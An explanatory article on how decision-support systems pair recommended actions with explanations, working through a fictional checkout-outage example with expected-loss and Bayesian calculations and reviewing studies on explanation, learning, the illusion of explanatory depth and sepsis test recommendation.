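# Explanations Paired with Recommended Actions: How People and AI Systems Can Analyse Problems Together

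## Background: explanations, recommended actions and joint analysis

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a hospital program that lists likely diagnoses for a doctor and a monitoring tool that proposes a repair when a website fails. Many of these systems pair a recommended action with an explanation. Designers hope the explanation will help users catch the system's mistakes and add knowledge the system lacks. Whether it helps depends on what it explains and on how much of the analysis is still open when the user sees it.

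Researchers define the field broadly. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, includes any system that supports decision-making. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of what they call advice-giving systems, which include medical expert systems and the recommender systems of online shops. The stakes vary widely across these systems, but their parts are much the same. A candidate action is any response being considered for a problem, including gathering more information before doing anything else. A recommendation is the candidate action or answer that the system marks as best. The definition includes answers because many systems give only a diagnosis or a classification and propose no treatment.

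People can err by accepting a recommendation that is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting one that is right (under-reliance). Researchers often attribute over-reliance to automation bias, the tendency to take an output as correct because a machine produced it, and under-reliance to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would have taken from a human. A remedy for one error can easily make the other worse. If a system is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts every recommendation will accept the wrong one too, but rejecting them all to avoid that mistake means losing nine right answers. Telling people to trust the system more, or less, only reduces one error by increasing the other. To do better than accepting or rejecting everything, they need some way to recognise which recommendations are wrong.

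### Two things to explain

The word "explanation" covers two accounts that are easy to confuse. A problem explanation is an account of what in the world is causing the problem, such as a diagnosis. A recommendation rationale is an account of why the system favours a given action or answer, for example which inputs weighed most heavily or which rule applied. Miller sets the two side by side for a doctor who uses a diagnostic program:

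| | Explaining the program's output | Explaining the patient's illness |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The AI diagnosis | The symptoms |
| Hypotheses | Ways in which the program may have reasoned | Medical conditions |
| Evidence | The model and information about how it works | Findings for and against each condition |
| What the doctor judges | What caused the program to give this diagnosis | How likely each condition is |

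The doctor is studying the program in the first case and the patient in the second, and a doctor who receives a computer diagnosis must do both at once. Robert Hoffman and colleagues, whose work Miller builds on, hold that people begin to guess why a system produced its output as soon as they start using it, whether or not it has explanation tools. Miller objects that much of the research on explainable AI supports this guessing about the machine, although the doctor's decision depends on the patient.

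The two accounts can overlap. If a program favours an antibiotic because it assigns a high probability to a bacterial infection, the problem explanation is part of the rationale. The two can also be entirely separate. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier comes with an accurate display of the image regions that drove its output, and the decisive region is a ruler beside the mole. The display gives the doctor no information about the mole, but it is a good rationale and a very useful one, because it reveals that the classifier is unreliable here. Rationales therefore still have a role even in Miller's scheme, where one criterion for good decision support is that people can understand how the tool works and when it fails.

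### The steps of a joint analysis

In a joint analysis, the person and the system work out together what is wrong and what to do about it. Miller describes the first half of that work with a model of abductive reasoning, which means forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how likely they are. The model goes back to the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce and has five steps.

1. Someone notices an event that does not fit their expectations, say a fever that persists after a course of antibiotics.
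2. They form hypotheses, which are possible causes that evidence can support or undermine. The bacterium may resist the drug, or the patient may have a virus.
3. They judge how plausible the hypotheses are by looking for evidence. This can rule some out, and it can also suggest new ones.
4. They settle on the hypothesis that best fits the observation and their earlier experience, perhaps only for the time being.
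5. They revise the conclusion when new evidence comes in.

A system can help at any of these steps. It can flag an unnoticed anomaly, add a cause that the doctor did not think of, or recalculate after the doctor corrects an input. The person often has evidence that the system lacks, and Miller wants the record of a decision to include that evidence, the alternatives the person rejected, and why they rejected them. A system that presents only a finished recommendation has carried out the first four steps without showing them, so the person can only accept or reject its conclusion.

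Gary Klein and colleagues found that expert decision makers first use intuition to narrow the possible explanations to a few likely ones, then examine these one at a time, rather than giving every possibility equal attention. They use each explanation to decide which facts to look for, and revise it in light of what they find. Miller also cites a doctoral study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

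If that result carries over to machine advice, the danger is in failing to test an early suggestion, not in receiving one. It may not carry over, because the trainees were testing their own ideas, and people may be less inclined to look for faults in an answer from a system with a reputation for accuracy.

### What a diagnosis leaves open

Abductive reasoning ends with a belief about a cause, and a person with a problem still has to act. The psychologists Frank Yates and Georges Potworowski list ten "cardinal decision issues" that any decision raises, which Miller uses to mark out what decision support should cover. Some concern the setting: why a decision is necessary at all (need), who will make it and how (mode), and how much effort to put into it (investment). Others arise once somebody has chosen, namely whether the other people involved will accept the decision (acceptability) and how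 to carry it out (implementation). The remaining five make up the core of the analysis:

- **Options:** which actions could meet the need?
- **Possibilities:** what could happen after each action?
- **Judgement:** which of those outcomes would actually happen?
- **Value:** how much would each person affected care about an outcome, for better or worse?
- **Trade-offs:** how should the decision maker balance the outcomes to settle on one action?

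A doctor who is sure that a resistant bacterium is causing a patient's fever can better judge what each drug would do, because a drug's effect depends on the cause of the illness. But the doctor still needs to know which drugs are available and whether this patient would rather risk hearing damage or spend another week in hospital. Two doctors can therefore agree on the diagnosis and recommend different treatments without either being wrong about the facts.

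Existing designs for decision support help least with values. Miller rates five approaches, ranging from bare recommendations to his own proposal, evaluative AI. An evaluative AI system shows evidence for and against options, usually without recommending one. He judges that none of the five helps determine what the people affected value. His ratings come from analysing the designs, not from measurements, but they point to a real gap. A recommendation depends on values, and if the user did not supply them, a developer or manager probably did in advance. An explanation that covers only the diagnosis will not reveal those values.

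### From MYCIN to explainable AI

Computer programs have paired advice with reasons since the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, helped doctors choose antibiotics for patients with blood infections or meningitis, and *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how its explanation facility worked. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating and the facts it had already established about the organism, such as its shape and its reaction to the gram stain. The rule said that if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY showed the next goal in the chain, and the command HOW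 traced an established fact back to a rule or to the doctor's own earlier answer. These commands showed how the program reasoned, but not always the medical basis for its rules. For example, one rule linked living in the San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection, but *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) points out that MYCIN contained no account of how living there causes an infection. MYCIN never entered routine patient care, as its builders acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, but this is weak evidence against explanations because Mueller and colleagues also report that a consultation took 20 minutes and that the wards had no computer terminals.

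By the 1980s some developers objected to the division of labour itself. With INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine, a doctor typically spent 60 to 90 minutes translating a case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, entering it and watching the program work towards a diagnosis. Randolph Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls the team realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they face a difficult case. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, named the old design the "Greek Oracle" model and held its ambitions partly responsible for the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, similarly complained that the user had become a data gatherer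 for a machine that kept control of the solution. The successor to INTERNIST-1, QMR, was a set of tools that gave answers within seconds or minutes. One of them made it an early critiquing system, in which the doctor proposed a diagnosis and the program listed the findings that fitted it and those that were missing. Research on explanation then dwindled for roughly two decades, until machine learning revived it in the 2010s under the name of explainable AI. Users, and often developers, could not tell how the new systems reached their outputs. Mueller and colleagues note that much of this newer work resembles the first generation in trying to make the inner workings of the system clear, so the old objection applies again. Tim Miller argues that a user who disagrees with the answer and finds the reasons unconvincing gets little further help.

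### The outage example

A small case shows how these parts fit together. Minutes after an online shop releases a new version of its software, errors at the checkout jump. The shop is fictional and its numbers are invented. A decision-support system assigns a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the release is faulty and 0.4 to the hypothesis that the database is overloaded. To keep the arithmetic simple, exactly one of these is true. The engineer on duty can roll back, which means restoring the previous version of the software, or add capacity to the database. The loss is the number of minutes that the outage lasts:

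| Candidate action | If the release is at fault (0.6) | If the database is at fault (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Add capacity | 50 minutes | 15 minutes |

Each action is quick if it matches the cause. If it does not, the engineer loses time on a useless repair and then has to start on the other one. The expected loss of an action is its loss under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis and summed:

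- Roll back: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 6 + 24 = 30 minutes
- Add capacity: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 + 6 = 36 minutes

The system therefore recommends rolling back. Its problem explanation is that the release probably caused the errors, since they began just after it. Its recommendation rationale is that rolling back has the lower expected loss, 30 minutes against 36. The rationale depends on both the diagnosis and the losses. If a mistaken rollback lost 80 minutes instead of 60, the expected loss of rolling back would rise to 38 minutes and adding capacity would become the better choice, although the release would still be the likelier cause. An engineer who saw only the problem explanation could not have predicted this change in the recommendation.

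The example also complicates the definition of over-reliance. With these probabilities, the database is at fault in four cases out of ten, and an engineer who follows the recommendation in those cases has a 60-minute outage instead of a 15-minute one. Although the advice turned out to be wrong, it was right given the information available, and following it was reasonable. An experimenter who knows the true answer to every test case can count the wrong recommendations that people accept. The engineer does not know the true answer and can only examine what went into the recommendation, namely the two probabilities, the four losses and the choice of just two actions. The engineer may know some of these better than the system does. For instance, an engineer who helped write the release may have good grounds for thinking that 0.6 is too high.

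## What an explanation adds to a recommended action

In the outage example, the engineer is advised to roll back because the expected loss is 30 minutes, against 36 for adding capacity. Suppose the engineer also knows that a few servers still run the old version, because the shop introduces new releases gradually, and that those servers are failing too. A faulty release would seldom cause this, though it could do so by, for instance, writing corrupt orders into the database that all the servers share. An overloaded database would very probably cause it. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.1 if the release is at fault and 0.9 if the database is.

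### The engineer's missing fact

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the finding under that hypothesis, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the release and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the database. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.42, gives the revised (posterior) probabilities:

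- Release at fault: 0.06 / 0.42 = 1/7
- Database at fault: 0.36 / 0.42 = 6/7

The losses in minutes stay as they were, so the new expected losses are:

- Roll back: 1/7 × 10 + 6/7 × 60 = 370/7, or about 52.9 minutes
- Add capacity: 1/7 × 50 + 6/7 × 15 = 140/7 = 20 minutes

Adding capacity is now better by about 33 minutes, but only if the system had not already counted the failures on the old servers. It may have counted them and still put the probability at 0.6 because other evidence against the release was strong. In that case the original figures stand, and an engineer who counted the failures again would choose the worse action and lose 6 minutes on average.

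An engineer who sees only "roll back" and knows a fact that counts against it cannot tell whether the system has already taken that fact into account. A recommendation rationale that lists the system's inputs lets them check. If it lists only the release time and the error logs from the updated servers, the engineer can see that the system never had data from the old ones. They can then enter the finding or do the calculation themselves. The problem explanation, that the errors began just after the release, would make an alert engineer suspect that this data was missing but would not confirm it.

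### Four jobs and their tests

An explanation can help a person in four ways. It can expose the premises behind a recommended action so that they can supply missing facts, let them predict what would happen if conditions changed, teach them something they can use in the next case, and help them justify the decision to others. An explanation may do one of these well and another badly, so we can infer little about the rest from evidence about one.

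To test whether an explanation exposes the system's premises, an experimenter can give people some facts that the system lacks and others that it has already used. A good explanation leads people to change the decision when a missing fact warrants it, and to leave it alone when the system has already counted the fact. Counting how often people overrule the system would not separate warranted changes from unwarranted ones. Doctors, like the engineer, often know things the system doesn't. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, discuss CheXplain, a prototype that helps physicians who are not radiologists to read chest X-rays. The physician usually has a specific question about the image, and knows findings from examinations and the patient's history that are not in it.

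Explanation research has paid little attention to information of this kind. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) used eleven surveys of the field to sort the contents of explanations into ten categories, and listed what a user could do with each. Almost every survey covered how the model works and comparisons between cases. No more than two covered knowledge from outside the model, or the model's assumptions about the user's circumstances, which is where an engineer or doctor would look for a gap.

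Prediction is easier to test. The experimenter changes a condition and asks what will follow before revealing the answer. For example, the experimenter might ask what the system would recommend if the release and the database were equally likely to be at fault. Someone who understands the rationale can work out that the system would switch to adding capacity, with an expected loss of 32.5 minutes against 35. Someone who remembers only that the system blames the release might expect a tie. This question tests predictions about the system, whereas a problem explanation supports predictions about the world, such as that errors will ease when fewer customers are shopping if the database is overloaded. A person may be good at only one of these kinds of prediction.

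Researchers can tell whether a system's explanations have taught people anything only by testing them on new cases without the system. Better answers while the advice is on the screen are not evidence of learning, because people can get them by copying.

Justification matters because people who make consequential decisions usually answer to someone else, such as a superior, a patient or a court. Ferreira and Monteiro argue that designers should treat justification as a central purpose of explanation. They use a distinction from Xie and colleagues, who built CheXplain. Explanations describe the program's own processing, such as how it handled the pixels, while justifications draw on outside information, such as how common a disease is or what similar images showed. Physicians often wanted justifications. Similarly, the engineer would defend a decision to overrule the system by pointing to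 the old servers, not to the weights in a model. Ferreira and Monteiro wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. A suitable test would give an independent colleague the record of each decision and check whether they could tell the well-founded decisions from the others. Checking only whether the colleague was convinced would not be enough, since a wrong explanation can also be persuasive.

### Understanding why

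Three of these jobs require the person to do more with the explanation than repeat it. Philosophers discuss this as "understanding why". An engineer who learns from a colleague that the database is at fault because the old servers are failing knows the reason, but may not know what to conclude if the facts change slightly. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), ties understanding to a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same in similar cases. An engineer with this ability would see that if the old servers were healthy, the evidence would point to the release. If the probabilities of the evidence are reversed, to 0.9 under a faulty release and 0.1 under an overloaded database, the probability of a faulty release rises from 0.6 to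 about 0.93.

Other philosophers reply that understanding is just knowledge of causes, and that the abilities come from having more of this knowledge. The dispute matters less than it may seem for assessing a decision-support system, because on either view a person who understands should cope with a changed case, and a test can check that. Hills's account does explain why telling people the reasons may not be enough, since people can gain knowledge at once from hearing a correct explanation but usually need practice to gain an ability.

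*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites educational research in which people learned by explaining things to themselves or to others. In a study by the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Joseph Williams, some participants explained why each of several pictured robots belonged to its type, while others described the robots. The participants who explained were more likely to discover a subtle rule that covered every robot, where an obvious rule covered only most of them. Looking for a general pattern when explaining can also hinder learning. In later experiments with Bob Rehder, explaining slowed learning when the pattern had exceptions, because people applied the pattern too widely.

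In these studies, the learners produced the explanations themselves. A decision-support system usually gives the user a finished explanation, and so may do the part of the work that the user would have learned from.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many evaluations of explainable AI use the simplest test of whether people have understood an explanation, which is to ask them. But feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, argues that people often overestimate how well they understand things, perhaps scientists as well as laypeople. Its evidence comes from experiments by Frank Keil and his co-authors, beginning with a 2002 study by Keil and Leonid Rozenblit.

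*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped after they tried to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is not just general overconfidence. Later researchers have found it in children and in experts.

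Part of the cause seems to be that people mistake being able to name a device's main parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also overestimate how much they will remember of what they can see now, seldom practise explaining mechanisms, and have no clear idea what a complete explanation would contain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. All of this could easily happen with a decision-support system. An engineer who uses its dashboard every day and can list its inputs might feel sure of how it reaches a recommendation without ever having tried to predict one.

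In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to test this. Their participants played private lenders on an invented lending website, where a program estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts about the loan request. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It explained each estimate with Shapley values, which here were the percentage points that each fact added to or subtracted from the average default rate of 32%. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimate by 7 points. A table showed 16 requests at a time, shaded red or blue according to these values, and participants could call up new requests or invent their own.

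Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and another 107 worked alone online. After exploring the explanations, they wrote down how the program worked, predicted its output in eight questions and saw how they had done. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the online group also did so before seeing any explanations:

| Stage just completed | With a moderator (40 people) | Online alone (107 people) |
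|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any. People had learned something about the program, though much less than they thought. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

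Each explanation covered a single loan request, so participants had to work out for themselves how the program behaved in general. Recordings of six participants thinking aloud suggest that this is where they went wrong. In a random forest, the effect of one fact can depend on the others, but a list of separate contributions doesn't show this. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks but missed that gender also mattered.

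The study does not show whether the explanations improved people's predictions, because everyone had seen them by the time of the test. Some of the final drop in ratings may also reflect disappointment at a low score on a hard test. But the study does show that ratings taken straight after people see an explanation can be too high, and that asking people to explain the system back does not reliably correct this. Writing an explanation clearly lowered the average rating in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, but hardly changed it in the online group, who worked alone and spent under 7. The online group mostly kept their confidence until they saw their results.

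The illusion could be stronger with conversational AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. Aslanov (2025) reports in a conference poster, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion, though a poster is weak evidence for this.

### Learning with and without a recommendation

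If feeling informed is not a sign of learning, an experiment has to measure learning directly. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) did this with a nutrition quiz. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what the person already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested, without help, what they had learned. Each participant answered 24 questions, covering eight facts in mixed order.

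Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each with a different kind of help from a simulated AI system that was always right. In one, participants saw a recommended answer with an explanation. In another, they answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the other, they saw only the explanation, for example that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out from it which meal was the right answer. All three experiments also included questions without AI help, after which participants learned whether they were right, either with or without an explanation.

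The scores below are normalised changes, which measure improvement as a share of the possible improvement. For example, someone who goes from 50% right to 75% right scores 0.5.

| AI help | People | Gain while the help was there | Learning from the AI help | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
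| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they were available. But when people saw a recommendation, they learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right, even though the recommendation came with a useful fact. When they saw the explanation without a recommendation, they learned about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment on a new sample and got the same result. The paper gives the size of that sample as both 270 and 300 people.

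They think people need to consider the reasons only when no answer is given, because they must then use the reasons to find one. This fits the results, but they never compared the three kinds of help within one experiment. The screen design also differed, with green arrows pointing at the explanation when it was shown alone and at the recommended answer otherwise. Explanations alone also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, according to a short questionnaire. Their learning score was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the rest.

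The explanations were also unusually easy to use. They were about the food rather than the program, and one short inference led from each to the right meal. If the engineer had only a list of findings about the servers, she would need a probability calculation and four estimated losses to choose an action, and many people would get this wrong under pressure. Leaving out the recommendation may therefore do more harm in a real outage than it did in the quiz. However, the participants had no special knowledge of nutrition and nothing at stake. Experts making serious decisions might read the reasons even when they are given a recommendation, though expertise doesn't guarantee this. Miller recalls a study in which expert board-game players had an AI assistant. Many gave little real attention to its recommendations, and typically gave no more to its explanations.

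### Explaining the likely mistake

One way to make people use an explanation is to withhold the recommendation. Another is to write the explanation around what they probably believe. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and took the second approach in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Most explanations list everything in favour of the recommended option. A contrastive explanation instead shows why that option was recommended over a particular alternative, and the researchers used the alternative a person is likely to have in mind.

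The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for instance, is 62 and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system scored each exercise with a weighted sum of how well it suited the person's fitness, goals and preferences. One set of weights came from an exercise scientist's choices and another from those of untrained online workers. For Natalie, the system recommended pilates, which scored highest under the scientist's weights. It treated resistance training as the likely mistake because it scored highest of the remaining exercises under the untrained workers' weights. The system then compared the two exercises feature by feature, using the scientist's weights, and kept only the features on which they differed. From these, the language model GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that resistance training may build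 more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

The analysis covered 628 people, each in one of five groups. They solved five cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The system was right in about 71% of the cases with help, where people without help managed about 30%. The figures for the last five cases, adjusted for how well each person did at the start, were:

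| Help during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| Own answer first, then contrasted with the recommendation | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned significantly more than those with one-sided explanations, and were about as accurate while they had help (56% against 58%). This qualifies the nutrition result, because people learned from an explanation even with a recommendation beside it. It is less clear whether predicting the mistake caused the improvement. The advantage over a randomly chosen exercise was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the seven exercises suit most people to some extent. One-sided explanations may also have taught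 people a little, but their small estimated advantage over no help was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Gajos and Mamykina also designed their explanations as contrasts, since the alternative is obvious when there are only two meals, but people who saw a recommendation did not learn from the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues stated the alternative explicitly, and their participants had 14 cases with help in which to pick up a few recurring principles. Either difference could explain why those participants learned better. Krzysztof Gajos is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both studies measured learning within a single session, so they don't show whether an engineer or doctor would remember any of it a month later.

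Better learning did not protect people from bad advice. When the system was wrong, people who saw the predicted mistake chose its recommendation 58% of the time, the same as people who saw one-sided explanations. That figure overstates the influence of the advice, because the wrong recommendations were exercises that untrained people tend to choose anyway. A fairer measure is accuracy on these cases, which was 14% for people with help and 29% for people without it. The experiment made recovery difficult because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the exercise compared with it was also wrong, and an even less likely choice. A person comparing the two would find good reasons to prefer the recommendation and no hint that the right answer was one of the other five.

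Among participants who had AI help, there was no correlation between how competent they felt and how much they had improved.

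## Working out candidate actions and explaining the choice among them

To compare expected losses, as in the outage example, a system needs hypotheses with their probabilities, candidate actions, an estimate of what each action would lead to under each hypothesis, and a judgement of how bad each outcome would be. A person checking the recommendation has to look at each of these separately, because an error in one does not show up in the others.

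### Lists and estimates

The hardest errors to notice are hypotheses and actions missing from the system's lists. Suppose a breakdown at the company that processes the shop's card payments caused the outage, and the system never considered that possibility. The probabilities of the two hypotheses it did consider still add up to 1, and it still recommends rolling back, although neither repair would help. An engineer who remembers that the payment company had trouble last week could add the missing hypothesis and a matching action, such as switching to another company, but only if the system displays its lists and accepts additions.

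Errors in the estimates matter only if they are large enough to change the decision. If p is the probability that the release is at fault, rolling back has an expected loss of 10p + 60(1 − p) minutes, and adding capacity has an expected loss of 50p + 15(1 − p) minutes. These losses are equal when p is 45/85, or about 0.53. The system's estimate of 0.6 is not far above this, so a fairly small error would reverse the recommendation. Including the threshold in the recommendation rationale also makes the engineer's task easier, because few people could say whether 0.6 is right, but an engineer might well have a view on whether the release is more likely than not to be the cause.

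### Whose values set the losses

Whether a mistaken rollback would lead to a 60-minute outage is a factual question, but someone has to choose to count only the minutes. *Cybertrust* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that responds to a cyberattack by recommending that its user disable an application on the compromised computer. This may remove the threat, but it could also endanger a mission that depends on the application. The system cannot take the mission into account if its designers left it out of the system's scope.

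Linkov and colleagues recommend multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods that keeps factual scores separate from value judgements. Each action gets a score on each criterion, and the people concerned decide how much weight to give each criterion. In the simplest version, an action's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

Suppose, for instance, that rolling back also spoils 200 recent orders, which staff must then re-enter by hand. An engineer who rolls back first always causes this extra work. One who adds capacity first causes it only if the release turns out to be at fault, because they then have to roll back after all, so the expected number of orders is 0.6 × 200 = 120. Two managers might accept all these figures and still disagree about how bad the extra work is:

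| | Roll back | Add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outage | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Expected orders to re-enter | 200 | 120 |
| Total if 20 orders are as bad as one minute | 30 + 10 = 40 | 36 + 6 = 42 |
| Total if 10 orders are as bad as one minute | 30 + 20 = 50 | 36 + 12 = 48 |

A manager who treats a minute of outage as equivalent to 20 orders should roll back, while one who treats it as equivalent to 10 should add capacity. Listing these weights in the rationale would show why the two managers disagree.

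Users could also learn what drives a recommendation by changing the inputs and watching the result. Linkov and colleagues imagine a car buyer who changes the income and family size entered into a system to see which affects its recommendation more. They prefer this to explaining the algorithm because they fear that demanding explanations would restrict AI to strategies that people already recognise. Their article argues for this approach but reports no experiment.

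They also argue that if a system is right more often than a person, the person should on average follow it when they disagree. This is correct for yes-or-no decisions, because exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement, so the one with the better overall record must be right in more of them. But there can be recognisable exceptions to this average, such as the case in which the system had no data from the old servers.

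### The value of a check

So far the engineer has chosen between two repairs, but they could also look at the old servers first. The value of doing so can be worked out before anyone knows what the engineer will find. With the same probabilities as before, the chance of finding them failing is 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for finding them healthy. After each result, the engineer would take the action that is then best:

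| Result of the check | Probability of this result | Probability that the release is at fault | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old servers failing | 0.42 | 0.14 | Add capacity | 20 minutes |
| Old servers healthy | 0.58 | 0.93 | Roll back | 13.45 minutes |

The expected loss of checking first is 0.42 × 20 + 0.58 × 13.45 = 16.2 minutes, compared with 30 for rolling back at once. If the check takes 3 minutes, during which the outage continues, the expected loss rises to 19.2 minutes, still well below 30. The check is worth making as long as it takes less than 13.8 minutes. Even an instant check that always identified the cause would only reduce the expected loss to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 minutes, so checking the old servers achieves most of the reduction that any information could provide.

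A check is worth doing only if at least one of its possible results would change the action. Suppose the engineer could search a list of known bugs in the new release. If the release is at fault, the search finds the bug with probability 0.2, and if the database is at fault, it finds nothing. The search therefore has a 12% chance of settling the diagnosis. If it finds nothing, the probability that the release is at fault falls to 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55. Since this is still above the threshold of 0.53, the engineer would roll back the release whether or not the search found a bug, so searching would only prolong the outage. The weight of evidence measures how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another, but not whether the finding is worth the wait. A useful rationale for a check would include what the engineer should do after each possible result.

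### Recommending tests for sepsis

Doctors face the same choice when they consider ordering a test. Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, can kill a patient within hours, but the standard blood culture takes at least eight hours to give a result. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had worked with the Epic Sepsis Module, a widely used program that calculates a risk score for each patient and sends an alert if the score is high.

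All six had come to ignore it. Many alerts were false, and others arrived after treatment had begun. One emergency doctor estimated that relying on the program would put her department three to four hours behind. The clinicians said they could treat the patient, gather more information, or wait to see how the illness developed, and the score did little to help them choose.

Zhang and colleagues then built a prototype called SepsisLab, which recommends laboratory tests. A neural network estimates the patient's risk of developing sepsis over the next four hours from their history, vital signs and available test results. For each missing result, the program draws many plausible values from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the network on them and measures how widely the predictions spread. To assess a test, it tries 500 possible results, recalculates the spread for each and averages the spreads.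 It lists the five tests that would reduce the spread most. Before ordering anything, a doctor can select one or more of these, such as a lactate test, and see how the projected risk and its range of uncertainty might change.

The researchers tested the method on hospital patients' records from the MIMIC-III database. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. The AUC was 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program selected. Three simpler models also came within 0.02 of their best performance with only selected results. These comparisons show that a few tests can be enough, but showing how much the ranking contributed would require a comparison with an equally small random selection.

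The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten patients' records, in sessions of about half an hour. All liked the test recommendations, though one warned against showing too much information at once. Their approval is weak evidence, since the design addressed their own complaints and nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved.

SepsisLab also ranks tests by how much they reduce uncertainty rather than expected loss. It could therefore recommend a test that, like the search for known bugs, would not change the decision. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 50%, a test that narrows the estimated risk from 60–95% to about 80% would not change the patient's treatment. The ranking also leaves out the cost and delay of each test, which the clinician must weigh. To rank tests by their value, the program would need estimates of how bad it is to treat a patient who does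 not have sepsis and how bad it is to miss one who does, and both are partly value judgements.

### Predictors and causes

Some explanations of predictions look like advice. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, a loan applicant might learn that the bank's program would have approved the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher. Such an explanation can accurately describe the program but still be a poor guide to action.

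One reason is that an input can predict an outcome without causing it. A monitoring program might predict checkout failures from the number of customer complaints. Deleting complaints would change the prediction but leave the checkout broken.

Changing one input can also change others. Suppose the program calculates a score by doubling the response time in seconds and adding the number of database connections in hundreds, and raises an alarm if the total is above 10. With a response time of 4 seconds and 400 connections, the score is 8 + 4 = 12. A correct counterfactual explanation is that a response time of 3 seconds would have prevented the alarm, since 6 + 4 = 10. The engineer adds web servers, which reduces the response time to 3 seconds but opens another 200 connections to the database. The score is now 6 + 6 = 12, so the alarm continues.

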